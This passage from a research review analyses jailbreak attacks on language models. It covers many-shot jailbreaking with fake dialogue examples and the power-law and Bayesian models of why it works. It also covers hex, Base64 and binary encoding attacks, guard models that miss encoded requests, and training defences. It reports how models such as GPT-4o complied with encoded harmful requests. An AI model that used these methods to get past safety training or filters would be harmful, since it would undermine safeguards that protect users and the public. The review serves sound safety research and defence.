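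The examples also matched the final question less closely than in the personality test, where every example concerned the same trait as the question. The standard HarmBench prompts mixed requests from six categories, and the group found that drawing all the examples from the final question's category raised the success rate, especially in shorter prompts. The categories with the lowest success rates contained few distinct requests, so they supplied few of the examples. The researchers therefore think that 31% may understate the attack's effectiveness, and they warn against taking a low rate in one category as a sign that the model is robust there.

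In their revised paper, Wei, Wang and Wang reached a success rate of 65% against GPT-4 on HarmBench with only 20 examples. GPT-4 had complied with 11% of the requests without any attack, and the judge and examples differed from those in the Anthropic study, so the two studies' results cannot be compared directly. They do suggest that the number of examples an attacker needs depends heavily on the model. Anil and colleagues concluded that existing safety training was enough to deal with the short version of the attack, which fits their results for Claude 2.0 better than Wei, Wang and Wang's results for GPT-4.

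### Examples on a different topic

The attack would be much less of a threat if the examples had to cover the same topic as the final question, because an attacker who wants dangerous information usually does not have it and so cannot write examples that contain it. Anil and colleagues tested whether the topics had to match by asking Claude 2.0 questions about deception after two kinds of prompt. One contained only examples from the discrimination topic, and the other contained examples from every topic except deception.

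The varied examples worked about as well as examples about deception itself, while the examples about discrimination alone failed. A plausible explanation is that varied examples show an assistant that will answer anything, and the model continues that pattern on a new topic. Examples of only one particular fault would not change the model's behavior elsewhere. The researchers suggested that a long and varied enough prompt might work as a "universal" jailbreak, which an attacker could reuse for any question.

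The researchers repeated the test with each of the four topics as the target, leaving that topic out of the examples. The attack became weaker on most of the topics, but it still improved steadily as they added examples. Deception was a favourable case, and a universal prompt would probably have to be longer than one made for a single topic.

The narrow set's failure also has more than one possible cause. Judging by the samples in the paper, the discrimination questions ask the model to argue for a prejudice, while those on other topics ask how to do something. The discrimination examples may have failed because they showed the wrong kind of answer, rather than because they all came from one topic. A narrow set of how-to questions would have helped separate the two explanations.

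In the insult setting, the attack still worked when the researchers changed the labels that mark who is speaking, for example by translating them into another language. The changes even seemed to make it more effective. The researchers suggested that safety training might not have covered the unfamiliar format, which is the same idea as mismatched generalisation. A filter that checks only for the standard labels would miss some versions of the attack. Combining the many-shot attack with other known jailbreaks lowered the number of examples it needed.

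These experiments varied the number, subject and format of the examples, but each added example also made the prompt longer. Later work, published in 2025, tested whether length alone can weaken a model's refusals.

### Who could use the attack

The basic version of the attack required a developer interface, because chat websites such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert a false conversation history. The researchers said this limit applied only to the basic version, but they did not measure how well an adapted version would work on a chat website. With developer access, the attack was easy to carry out. It needed no lengthy search for the right wording, and the researchers noted that a publicly available model without safety training could write the examples.

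Anthropic gave the attack's simplicity as one reason for publishing it. Researchers had already described the short version, and with so much attention on long context windows, the company expected others to discover the long one soon if they had not already. It also argued that the models of 2024 did not yet pose truly catastrophic risks but that later ones might, so it was better to find and fix such weaknesses early. It briefed other AI developers in confidence before publishing and added some defences to its own systems.

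## Why more examples work: the power law and its explanations

The negative log-likelihood of Claude 2.0's harmful answers fell smoothly with more examples, along a power law, although its shift from refusing to complying looks sudden in a count of successful attacks. Anil and colleagues proposed a mechanism inside the model that could produce such a law. Other researchers explain the trend as statistical inference, in which each example is evidence about what kind of assistant the conversation contains.

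### The fitted law

The law has three constants:

NLL(n) = C n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples in the prompt, and NLL is the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer, averaged over many final questions and many random sets of examples. C sets the starting level, since the value with one example is C + K. The exponent α sets how fast the value falls as n grows, and K is the floor it approaches. If K is zero, each doubling of n multiplies the value by 2^(−α), and a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes shows a straight line with slope −α and intercept C, its height at one example. If K is above zero, the line levels off as n grows.

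The researchers measured the negative log-likelihood by putting an existing harmful answer after the final question and adding up the negative log-probabilities of its tokens. Because the model did not have to write the answer, the measure can detect changes that a count of successes misses. If the probability of a harmful answer were one in a billion with one example and one in a million with 16, a test of 200 questions would almost certainly find no successes either way, but the negative log-likelihood would fall from 20.7 to 13.8. A developer could fit the power law to results from short prompts like these and estimate how long a prompt would have to be for the attack to work.

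The value reflects the probability of one exact wording, so it differs from a success rate, which counts any harmful answer. For malicious requests to Claude 2.0, the average value was still in the hundreds with 64 examples. A value of 400 corresponds to a probability of about 10^(−174), yet with 64 examples the model gave harmful replies to between 14% and 37% of the questions, depending on the topic. The two measures are much closer on the yes-or-no personality questions, where the whole answer is one word.

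### What the constants mean for an attacker

With K = 0, the number of examples needed to bring the value down to a target T is

n = (C / T)^(1/α)

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the formula. The target is 1, which for a one-word answer means a probability of about 37%.

| Case | C | α | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 0.5 | 400 |
| C doubled | 40 | 0.5 | 1,600 |
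| α halved | 20 | 0.25 | 160,000 |

At roughly 300 tokens per example, about the length in the Anthropic study, these prompts would take 120,000, 480,000 and 48 million tokens. The first two fit in a context window of a million tokens. Doubling C only makes the attacker write a longer prompt, while halving α makes the prompt too long for current context windows. Raising K above the target would stop the attack at any prompt length. Later studies of safety training therefore looked at which of these constants the training changed.

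The law cannot be right for very short prompts. With no examples at all, n^(−α) is infinite, although a model always gives a harmful answer some probability. Anil and colleagues therefore also fitted a bounded power law:

NLL(n) = C (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K

The new constant, n_c, is roughly the number of examples at which the curve changes from flat to falling as a power law. With no examples, the value is C + K. On the psychopathy questions, this version described an older family of Anthropic models well even at small n. The researchers acknowledged that it might fit better simply because it has one more constant to adjust.

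### A model with one attention head

Fitting a power law to the data does not explain why the data follow one. In an appendix to the April 2024 version of their paper, Anil and colleagues showed how a much simplified language model could produce a power law.

The simplified model uses a single attention head, a component that collects information from earlier tokens. The head gives each earlier token a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the tokens' information, which is stored as vectors (lists of numbers). The derivation assumes that everything the examples contribute to the final question passes through this head. It also assumes that the head gives every example the same score, a₁, and otherwise attends only to the marker at the start of the text, with score a₀.

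The weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. Writing c for e^(a₀ − a₁), the start marker gets a weight of c/(n + c) and each example gets 1/(n + c). If the start marker contributes the vector v₀ and example i contributes vᵢ, the output of the head is

hₙ = [c/(n + c)] v₀ + [n/(n + c)] × (the average of v₁ to vₙ)

As n grows, the start marker's share shrinks towards zero and the output approaches v, the average contribution over all possible examples. How fast the output approaches v depends on the examples.

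If the examples are identical, each one contributes exactly v. The error, meaning the distance from the limit, is then

hₙ − v = [c/(n + c)] (v₀ − v)

For large n this shrinks as 1/n, so ten times as many examples leave about a tenth of the error.

When examples vary, each contributes something of its own as well as the common instruction. In the paper's illustration, a prompt pairs things with their colours, such as "banana" with "yellow" and "blood" with "red". Every pair contributes the instruction to name the colour, but the "blood" pair also contributes a push towards the word "red". These individual parts partly cancel when the head averages them. By the central limit theorem, the average of n independent parts has a typical size proportional to 1/√n. This shrinks more slowly than the start marker's share, so it makes up most of the error in a long prompt. Reducing this average to a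 tenth of its size takes a hundred times as many examples.

Finally, the rest of the model turns the head's output, hₙ, into a probability of the harmful answer. When hₙ is near its limit, a small change in it changes that probability roughly in proportion, so the probability approaches its own limit at the same rate. The negative log-likelihood does too, provided the limiting probability is not zero. The result is a power law with α = 1 for identical examples and α = 1/2 for varied ones.

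The NeurIPS version of Anil and colleagues' paper changes the second result. The random errors from varied examples raise the probability of a harmful answer for some prompts and lower it for others. Averaging over many prompts cancels these effects, and the remaining error shrinks as 1/n. A single prompt still typically differs from the limit by an amount proportional to 1/√n, but the fitted law describes an average, so the revised model predicts an exponent of 1 in both cases.

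Real models have many heads in many layers, and these heads may not weigh every example equally. The proportional step also holds only near the limit, but the attack starts to matter when harmful answers are still rare. Anil and colleagues did not test the mechanism on a real model and left that for future work. Their derivation makes it plausible that attention would produce a power law, but it is not evidence that Claude 2.0 works this way.

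### Is the attack ordinary in-context learning?

In Anthropic's public summary, Anil and colleagues describe the attack as a special case of in-context learning. Their main evidence is that harmless tasks follow the same kind of curve. They gave the model that Anthropic later fine-tuned into Claude 2.0 examples from six standard tests of trivia, logic, common sense and similar skills. On each test, the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer fell as a power law in the number of examples. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), a Google DeepMind study from the same month as *Many-shot jailbreaking*, also reports significant gains on a wide variety of harmless tasks when prompts contain hundreds or thousands of examples.

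Changes to the format support the same conclusion. When Anil and colleagues changed the labels for user and assistant, the intercept of the curve moved but its slope hardly did. To see how a model handled unfamiliar labels, they first used 1,000 ordinary conversations to work out how its internal activity differs between the user's label and the assistant's. They then replaced the labels in 100 other conversations with unrelated words, such as "banana" for the user and "orange" for the assistant. Over the first few exchanges, the internal activity at each word came to resemble the activity at the label it had replaced. The model was evidently learning the format from the prompt. This is more direct evidence than a matching curve, but it concerns how the model learns who is speaking, and the model could learn to comply in a different way.

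The matching curves are weaker evidence than they seem. Many unrelated processes produce power laws, and a formula with three adjustable constants can fit almost any curve that falls smoothly and then levels off. For example, in the revised derivation with one attention head, the averaging of varied examples and the shrinking weight of the start marker each give an exponent of 1, so the exponent is not enough to tell which was at work. The harmless tests also used the model before fine-tuning, while the attacks used the finished Claude 2.0. A stronger test would disable the components that a model uses to learn harmless tasks from examples and check whether the attack stops working too.

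If the components that make the many-shot attack work also let the model learn from a user's legitimate examples, a developer who weakens them to stop the attack will make that learning worse too. If the components are separate, a developer might be able to stop the attack and leave that learning intact.

### Examples as evidence

According to the Bayesian explanation, a language model has to infer what kind of text a prompt is in order to continue it well, because it learned from text by many kinds of writer. After safety training, a single compliant answer in the prompt does little to change that inference, but a hundred are unlikely to come from an assistant that refuses.

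Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, put this idea into mathematical form a year before the many-shot study. They treat a model as a mixture of two components:

P = w P₋ + (1 − w) P₊

P₋ is a badly behaved source of text, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and w is the weight of the bad source before the model has read any prompt. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the bad source after a prompt are

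[w/(1 − w)] × [P₋(prompt) / P₊(prompt)]

Each sentence typical of the bad source multiplies the odds in favor of that source by about e^β, where β measures how easily the two sources can be told apart. If the odds start near w, they reach one to one after about log(1/w)/β sentences.

The change can be abrupt, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose w is one in a million and each example is twice as likely to come from the bad source as from the good one. After ten examples the odds of the bad source are about one to a thousand, so the model still behaves well. After 20 they are roughly even, and after 30 they are about a thousand to one in favour of the bad source. If the bad source were a thousand times rarer at the start, the attacker would need only ten more examples.

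Wolf and colleagues used this reasoning to prove that if a model contains a bad component distinct enough from the rest, some prompt will bring out that component's behaviour, however small w is. Safety training that makes a behaviour rare without removing it would then leave the model vulnerable to a long enough prompt. The theorem applies to real models only if they contain such a component, and no one knows how to extract one to check.

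The researchers tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat. As a stand-in for the bad component, they fine-tuned a copy of the model to take the negative side of agreeableness, then prompted the original with the copy's sentences. The original adopted the behaviour after about three sentences, close to the length they had estimated from the theory. Claude 2.0 needed dozens or hundreds of examples before it often answered malicious requests. The theory can explain this difference if β is much smaller for those requests, but nobody had measured it, so the Claude result neither confirms nor contradicts the theory.

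The two explanations also predict different curves. If β is constant, the probability of bad behaviour follows an S-shaped curve. Once the bad source dominates, the remaining gap closes exponentially, faster than any power law. Wolf and colleagues note that β may shrink as the prompt grows, which would allow other shapes. This makes the theory more realistic but harder to refute from the shape of the curve alone.

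Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned the same idea into a formula that researchers can fit to data. For an attack with two kinds of conversation, one where the assistant complies and one where it refuses, the formula is

p(n) = [w a^(sn+1) + (1 − w) b^(sn+1)] / [w a^(sn) + (1 − w) b^(sn)]

Here p(n) is the probability that the next answer is compliant after n examples, and w is the starting weight of the compliant kind of conversation. A compliant answer has probability a in that kind of conversation and a lower probability b in the other. The constant s measures how much the model learns from each example. With no examples, p is the weighted average of a and b, and with very many it approaches a.

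The derivation assumes that the examples are identical, but real examples vary in how much they reveal, so Arora and colleagues added s. An advantage of this formula over the power law is that each constant has a meaning. They fitted it to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning and found that the tuning had lowered w, the starting weight, for harmful behaviour, but that enough examples still overcame the reduction.

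### How well each law fits

Arora and colleagues compared their law with the power law, the bounded power law and a logistic curve, which is S-shaped when n is on a logarithmic scale. They first trained small models from scratch on sequences generated by five random processes, so they knew what the models had to learn. They then tested seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The tests included two reasoning tests, three personality tests and a many-shot attack built from HarmBench. The figures below are average errors divided by the average observed probability, so lower is better.

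| Law | Artificial data, all points | Artificial data, predicted from the first 5% | Real models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.0274 | 0.0621 | 0.1675 |
| Bounded power | 0.0272 | 0.1138 | 0.1637 |
| Logistic | 0.0268 | 0.0814 | 0.1599 |
| Bayesian | 0.0279 | 0.0493 | 0.1628 |

The Bayesian law did best at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%, which is the most useful test for forecasting an attack from short prompts. But this advantage depended on simplifications that reduced the number of constants. Without them, the law's error on the same test was 0.1820, worse than every law in the table. On the real models, most of the differences between the laws were not statistically significant. The choice of model affected the error far more than the choice of law. Errors were about 0.07 on Llama 3.1 8B and about 0.29 on Gemma 2B with every law.

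Arora and colleagues also measured the errors in ordinary probabilities rather than their logarithms. On this measure, a law that predicts one in a million when the true probability is one in a billion has almost no error, although the negative log-likelihood is most useful in that range. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which law best describes the early stages of an attack. They conclude that the behaviour of real models is compatible with Bayesian inference, but say they have not proved that the models perform it.

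They do reject the simplified model with one attention head as the real mechanism, because they think curves that level off at both ends fit real models better than a pure power law does. Their results give this objection limited support, since most of the differences were not significant. The pure power law is also only an approximation to what the head does. For identical examples, the exact error contains the factor c/(n + c) = (1 + n/c)^(−1), a bounded power law with an exponent of 1 that levels off at both ends.

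### Does the attack work better on larger models?

Anil and colleagues attacked models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family and fitted a power law to each. Larger models tended to need fewer examples and had larger exponents, so they learned faster from the prompt. The researchers found this worrying because the most capable models could do the most harm. The pattern would also fit the view that the attack is in-context learning, which larger models often do better. The single attention head does not explain the pattern, since it gives the same exponent at any size.

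An appendix to the same paper gives a different picture. There the researchers used the older family of models, with up to 52 billion parameters, and fitted one law to all the sizes together:

NLL(n, N) = Cₙ (1 + n/n_c)^(−αₙ) + C_N (1 + N/N_c)^(−α_N)

N is the number of parameters in the model. The first term depends only on the number of examples and the second only on model size, so the exponent αₙ is the same for every model. A larger model therefore has a lower floor but learns from added examples at the same rate. This law fitted TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It did not seem to hold for the psychopathy questions, which are the closest of the three to a jailbreak.

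Part of the disagreement may come from how the floor is handled. Suppose two models both follow 10 n^(−0.5) + K, where the floor K is 5 for the smaller model and 1 for the larger. Between one example and 100, the smaller model's value falls from 15 to 6 and the larger model's from 11 to 2. Fitting a straight line through those endpoints on logarithmic axes, which assumes a floor of zero, would give exponents of about 0.20 and 0.37. The larger model would appear to learn almost twice as fast, although both have a true exponent of 0.5.

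The results also come from different model families and tasks, all tested by one company on private models. Even if size makes the attack easier among otherwise similar models in a family, each new commercial model is not necessarily more vulnerable than the last, because developers change the safety training and filters at the same time.

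## October 2024 to 2026: requests written in hexadecimal

On 28 October 2024, the security researcher Marco Figueroa reported that he had got past ChatGPT's safeguards by writing a request in hex. His post for the AI security platform 0DIN, *ChatGPT-4o Guardrail Jailbreak* (Figueroa, 2024), describes how he asked for code to exploit a known flaw in Docker, a tool for running software in isolated containers. Plain-English instructions around the hex told the model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to decode the text and act on it, and it wrote the code.

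This was a single demonstration on a deployed service, and the post gives no success rate. Figueroa says the same request in plain English would ordinarily trigger the safeguards, but reports no test of that. It is unclear whether the code worked. Figueroa calls it "almost identical" to code that another researcher had published, but the web address of the published code refers to a different vulnerability from the one in the request. The link may be a mistake, or ChatGPT may have written code for the wrong flaw. ChatGPT ran the code on its own system, and Figueroa mentions no trial against a vulnerable copy of Docker. The request also told the model to search the web, so if its code does resemble public code, it may have found the code there. The post is reasonable evidence that GPT-4o complied once, but only weakly supports the claim that the answer was useful to an attacker.

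Figueroa offered two untested explanations for the attack's success: safeguards that look for harmful wording miss it in hex, and the model carries out the steps of a task one at a time without judging where they lead. The second is hard to reconcile with how these models work, because a model can draw on the whole prompt as it writes each token, as Figueroa says elsewhere in the post. The first is more plausible, but the safeguard that fails could be the model's own training, a separate filter or both. Someone using ChatGPT cannot tell which, so models that run without a filter make a better test.

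### Hex Injection

Gu and Liu (2025) tested five such models in *Assessing Vulnerabilities in State-of-the-Art Large Language Models Through Hex Injection*, a two-page student paper at AAAI, a major AI conference. They took 50 harmful prompts from a public collection and added a role-play opening and ending to each, in plain English. The topic in the middle was also in plain English in one version and in hex in the other, which they called Hex Injection. Each attempt started in a fresh session, and the replies were checked by hand for content that someone could act on.

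The table shows how many attempts succeeded. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Topic in plain English | Topic in hex |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1 of 50 (2%) | 47 of 50 (94%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 of 50 (6%) | 42 of 50 (84%) |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37 of 50 (74%) | 43 of 50 (86%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 of 150 (0%) | 25 of 150 (17%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 0 of 200 (0%) |

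On the two 70B models, the difference is far too large to be due to chance. Both versions contained the same role-play, so the hex must have caused the difference. This kind of comparison, which many encoding studies lack, is the paper's main strength.

The abstract gives a success rate of 94% for "Llama 3 and 3.1 models", but only Llama 3.1 70B reached it. That model was tested on 50 prompts, so the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 84% to 98%. Across all four Llama models, hexadecimal encoding succeeded in 114 of 450 attempts, or 25%.

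The gain on Gemma 2 may be due to chance. Role-play alone had worked on 37 of the 50 prompts, so adding hex could produce at most 13 more successes. If hex made no difference, two independent sets of 50 attempts would still differ by six or more successes about one time in five. Both versions used the same prompts, so comparing results prompt by prompt would be more sensitive, but Gu and Liu published only totals.

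The result for Llama 3 8B is also less certain than it may seem from the 25 successes. Gu and Liu made 150 attempts with 50 prompts, so they presumably tried each prompt three times. Repeated tries at the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less evidence than the same number of tries at different prompts.

Manual review avoids the worst errors of phrase-matching, but Gu and Liu do not report how many people reviewed the replies, how often the reviewers agreed or whether they knew which version had produced each reply. These details matter because the larger models sometimes decoded the topic wrongly and continued anyway. Such a reply could look harmful without answering the question, and Gu and Liu do not explain how the reviewers counted it.

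Gu and Liu did not test hex without the role-play. On the Llama models, role-play alone almost never worked, so the hex was necessary, but the role-play may have been necessary too. In 2023, Wei and colleagues tested a version of their Base64 attack with no accompanying text or instructions. A similar test with hex would have helped separate the effect of the encoding from that of the role-play.

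### Filters and safety training

Hex could work because filters do not recognise it, because safety training did not cover it, or both. Filters probably do not explain Gu and Liu's results, since people usually run open-weight models without them. The Llama models themselves refused the plain prompts, and hex stopped them from refusing, which fits mismatched generalisation.

Filters can also miss harmful requests written in hex. *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, two open-weight models that label requests as safe or unsafe, on 100 harmful requests in plain English and in 19 encodings. Llama Guard 3 blocked 98 of the plain English requests and WildGuard blocked 99, but neither blocked any in hex or Base64. Llama Guard 3 also blocked 23 of 100 harmless plain English requests on similar topics, and WildGuard blocked 45, so the misses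 were not simply due to general permissiveness.

A guard that passes a harmful hex request may have failed to decode it, or may have decoded it and still labelled it safe. More training in labelling requests would help only in the second case. To find out which had happened, Zhang and colleagues used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They trained it to tell harmful from harmless requests in plain English, then applied it to the encoded ones. In their first analysis, Llama Guard 3 seemed to recognise 77% of the harmful requests in one version of the Caesar cipher but blocked none. However, the general-purpose model the guard was built on could not decode that cipher, so the probe had probably picked up surface features of the text. After adding stricter checks, the researchers could not say whether either guard had decoded hex.

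A guard may catch a request more easily if only part of it is encoded. In *The TIP of the Iceberg*, Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025) encoded the words most likely to cause a refusal and left the rest readable, much as Gu and Liu did with the topic. With these words in Base64, Llama Guard 3 still detected 61% of the prompts, compared with 98% in plain English. A list of forbidden words detected none. Both studies took their requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, but surrounded them with different instructions. The readable text probably gave Llama Guard 3 enough clues to catch many of the prompts. If so, it might catch some Hex Injection prompts too, although neither study tested this.

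### Do jailbreaks share a mechanism?

Mismatched generalisation describes a gap in a model's training but does not explain what happens inside the model when a jailbreak succeeds. If every successful jailbreak caused the same internal change, developers could look for that change to detect hexadecimal requests, many-shot prompts and future attacks.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested whether a model's internal activity can predict if an attack will succeed. They applied 35 attack methods, including many-shot prompts and text with letters replaced by similar-looking digits, to 300 harmful requests. They ran the resulting prompts, more than 10,000 in total, on five small open-weight models, and an automatic judge labelled each reply as a success or a failure for the attack. The researchers then trained probes to predict the label from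 the model's internal activity at the last token of the prompt, before it began its reply. Half of the examples were successes, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The probes were right more than 80% of the time on three of the models and at least 70% on the other two.

The probes did much worse on attacks they had not been trained on. Kirch and colleagues took the ten most successful methods, trained probes on nine and tested them on the tenth, repeating this for each method. Average accuracy was usually below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The exception was a Mistral model that had received no explicit safety training. The researchers concluded that different attacks succeed through different features of the prompt.

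The researchers also changed the models' internal activity directly to test whether the patterns found with the probes affect behaviour. Pushing the activity towards the pattern associated with successful attacks nearly doubled the attack success rate, and pushing it the other way made the models refuse more often. The patterns therefore influenced whether a model complied, even though they were not common to all attacks.

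This is evidence that a detector trained on other jailbreaks may not catch requests written in hex. It does not rule out a shared mechanism, which, as Kirch and colleagues acknowledge, could exist in a form their probes could not detect. Their models also had only about 3 to 8 billion parameters, and Gu and Liu's results suggest that models of that size often cannot decode hex.

Attacks that prevent a refusal in different ways may still depend on the same parts of the model to write the harmful answer. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) argues that one mechanism produces harmful responses on many subjects. It compares models before and after pruning, which removes selected weights. One test used 150 harmful requests in Base64 and scored the replies from 0 to 1 on the StrongREJECT scale. Pruning cut the share of replies scoring above 0.3 from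 20.9% to 2.0% on Qwen2.5 14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and from 17.8% to 3.1% on the 32B version. These results are compatible with those from the probes, which examined the prompt rather than the answer. They also suggest that a defence might not need to recognise every encoding, although two models and one encoding are limited evidence for that.

### Decoding ability and vulnerability

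Gu and Liu found the 8B models less vulnerable than the larger ones, and noted cases where an 8B model gave no harmful answer because it had failed to decode the prompt. They had expected the 8B models to be more vulnerable because those models reason less well.

Tests of Base64 show the same limit. The pruning study left out Llama 3.1 8B because it could not decode Base64, and dropped ROT13 because none of the study's models could decode it. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), Base64 succeeded between 0% and 1.5% of the time on five open-weight models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. One of them, Llama 3 8B, never complied with a Base64 request but complied with 9.0% of requests written without vowels, which are much easier to read. Its resistance to Base64 was therefore probably due more to its limited ability to read the encoding than to its safety training.

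The hex attack succeeded 17% of the time on Llama 3 8B and never on Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model with the same number of parameters, so size alone does not determine whether it works. The newer model could have better safety training or be worse at decoding hex, and Gu and Liu do not separate the two explanations.

More capable models are better at decoding. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a study by Anthropic, applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used a cipher, to harmless biology questions and measured how much accuracy the models lost. Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five Claude models, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at length before answering. The researchers also read transcripts from three of the models and found that accuracy correlated with decoding success (0.793). Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers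 that Haiku 4.5 could not, including one that converts text to hex twice.

That study measured how well models answer encoded questions, not whether they will answer harmful ones. It did find that the loss of quality encodings often cause shrinks as models improve, which makes that loss less reassuring as a limit on attacks. Newer models can also use more encodings. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 produced only gibberish in a made-up letter cipher that Gemini 3 and models in the GPT-5 series could use.

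Between April and June 2025, Nguyen, Kumar and colleagues sent ten harmful requests in Base64 to 14 models for *Experimental Evaluation of Non-Natural Language Prompt Injection Attacks on LLMs*. Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B did not understand the requests and replied about something else. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o gave harmful answers to some of them, and xAI's Grok 3 complied with most. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash decoded the requests, warned that they were harmful and refused.

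Ten requests are too few to rank the models, but the replies fit the pattern seen in 2023, in which models become more vulnerable once they can read an encoding and less vulnerable once their safety training carries over to the decoded text. Gu and Liu's finding that larger models were more vulnerable is therefore best read as a result about the Llama models of 2024.

### Other encodings and the problem of counting

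The average success rate for Base64 in the study of 14 models was 0.46, but this number is misleading. The researchers sorted replies into harmful, unrelated, unclear and two kinds of refusal, then counted everything except refusals as a success. The average therefore counts models that could not decode Base64 and wrote about something harmless as jailbroken, along with those that complied.

Two 2026 studies report very different results for Base64 requests to the same model, Qwen2.5 14B. In the pruning study, 20.9% of the unpruned model's replies scored above 0.3 for harmfulness, while *Fail-Closed Alignment* gives a success rate of 1.5%. Both figures depend on the test as well as the model. Different questions may account for part of the gap, and so may the threshold, since a score of 0.3 can indicate an answer that is only slightly useful.

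Berezin and colleagues compared plain and partly encoded requests on several models and used another language model to judge the replies. Its verdicts matched a manual check on 92 of 100 replies. Plain requests succeeded between 1% and 6% of the time. When key words were encoded in Base64, the success rates were 54% on GPT-4o, 45% on Llama 3, 70% on Llama 3.1 70B and 73% on Llama 3.2 3B.

This attack did not always require a model to decode anything, so the result for Llama 3.2 3B may not contradict the evidence that small models cannot decode Base64. The researchers wrote their prompts at three levels of difficulty, and the easiest gave away the hidden word. The successful attacks with Base64 also took an average of five to seven queries each, so the rates reflect several attempts per request, whereas Gu and Liu's 70B results came from one attempt per prompt.

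In a separate experiment, Berezin and colleagues addressed whether an encoding needs role-play to work, a question Gu and Liu had left open. They ran their attacks with and without wording that attributed the request to someone else, which is similar to role-play. This wording generally helped on four of the six models. On GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 it sometimes made the attacks less successful, perhaps because the developers had trained those models against well-known role-play attacks. The encoded attacks still worked without the wording, which makes it more plausible that hex alone would have worked on the large Llama models, though this would need to be tested directly.

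The same experiment provides some evidence that the models were reacting to the sensitive words themselves. For one of the four requests, without the extra framing, GPT-4o complied 17% of the time on average when the prompt revealed the hidden word and about 37% of the time when it did not, even though the request meant the same thing in both cases.

In *BitBypass*, Nakka and Saxena (2025) hid even less of the request, writing only one sensitive word in binary. They tested five models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Direct requests succeeded 0% to 32% of the time, depending on the model and the test set, while requests with the binary word succeeded 48% to 78% of the time. The attack also placed a long set of instructions in the system role, so an attacker would need a developer's access.

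The direct requests did not include those instructions, so the effect of the binary is hard to isolate. When Nakka and Saxena removed parts of the instructions, the success rate on one model fell by almost 68 percentage points. Much of the attack's success therefore came from the text around the binary, as it had with CipherChat. Gu and Liu's design isolates the effect of encoding better because they changed only the form of the topic.

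All three studies tested Llama 3.1 70B. Hex with role-play succeeded 94% of the time, Base64 70%, and binary between 48% and 78%. These rates are hard to compare because the studies used different questions, judges and surrounding text. But three groups of researchers, using three encodings, found that the model often answered partly encoded requests that it would usually refuse in plain English. Their agreement is stronger evidence of a real weakness than any single rate.

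### Tests on the models of 2026

Most of the models in these studies are now old. The closest thing to a test on recent ones is *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), which reports attacks on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 through a developer interface. One part of the experiment applied six fixed techniques to 7,826 harmful requests. The techniques included Base64, letter ciphers, splitting a request into pieces and standard role-play. A reply counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, classified it as harmful.

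Of the 46,956 attempts on each model, 80 (0.17%) succeeded on Opus 4.8 and 17 (0.04%) on Fable 5. Franco gives only the combined result for the six techniques. The total is exactly six attempts per request, so each technique presumably accounted for 7,826 of them. Even if every success had come from Base64, its success rate would have been about 1.0% on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5. In 2023, Base64 had succeeded on more than a third of prompts with both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The requests and judges differed, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of this size.

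The true rates could be somewhat higher, because any harmful reply that the automatic scorer missed never reached the five judges and counted as a failed attack. But Franco did not try to reproduce all the filters and monitoring of a deployed service, which would make attacks less likely to succeed. The test did not include Fable 5.1, the newest model in the study.

Franco does not name hex among the techniques. Models that resist Base64 this well may also resist hex, since both are public encodings common in code, but the result does not establish this. Franco also reports no test of combined techniques, so the result does not cover Gu and Liu's combination of a hex topic with plain-English role-play.

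Attacks that adapted to the model's replies succeeded much more often. When another language model searched for new wordings and used the target's replies to choose among them, it succeeded on 8.52% of the requests against Opus 4.8 and 5.02% against Fable 5. The successful requests that Franco examined were in readable English and gave a plausible reason for asking.

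## 2024 to 2025: can training remove the many-shot effect?

By 2026 the strongest models refused almost all requests written in simple encodings. The many-shot attack is harder to train against, because it uses plain text and relies on the model's ability to learn from examples, which developers want to keep. In 2024 Anil and colleagues found that extra training only increased the number of examples the attack needed. But in 2025 Ackerman and Panickssery found that extra training almost eliminated the effect, at least for prompts with up to 48 examples.

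The disagreement is about how training changes the power law that relates the attack's effectiveness to the number of examples in the prompt. If training only raises the intercept, an attacker can compensate with a longer prompt, but reducing the exponent to zero would make extra examples useless.

### Training that raises the intercept

Anil and colleagues began with ordinary safety training, which contained no many-shot prompts. They tested a model at several points during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. As training went on, harmful answers to short prompts became less likely, so the intercept rose. The exponent did not fall, so each doubling of the number of examples still helped the attack as much as before. Reinforcement learning can also change how certain a model is about everything it writes, which could move the intercept without making the model safer. The researchers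 imitated this effect by rescaling the model's probabilities, but the effect was much too small to explain the rise.

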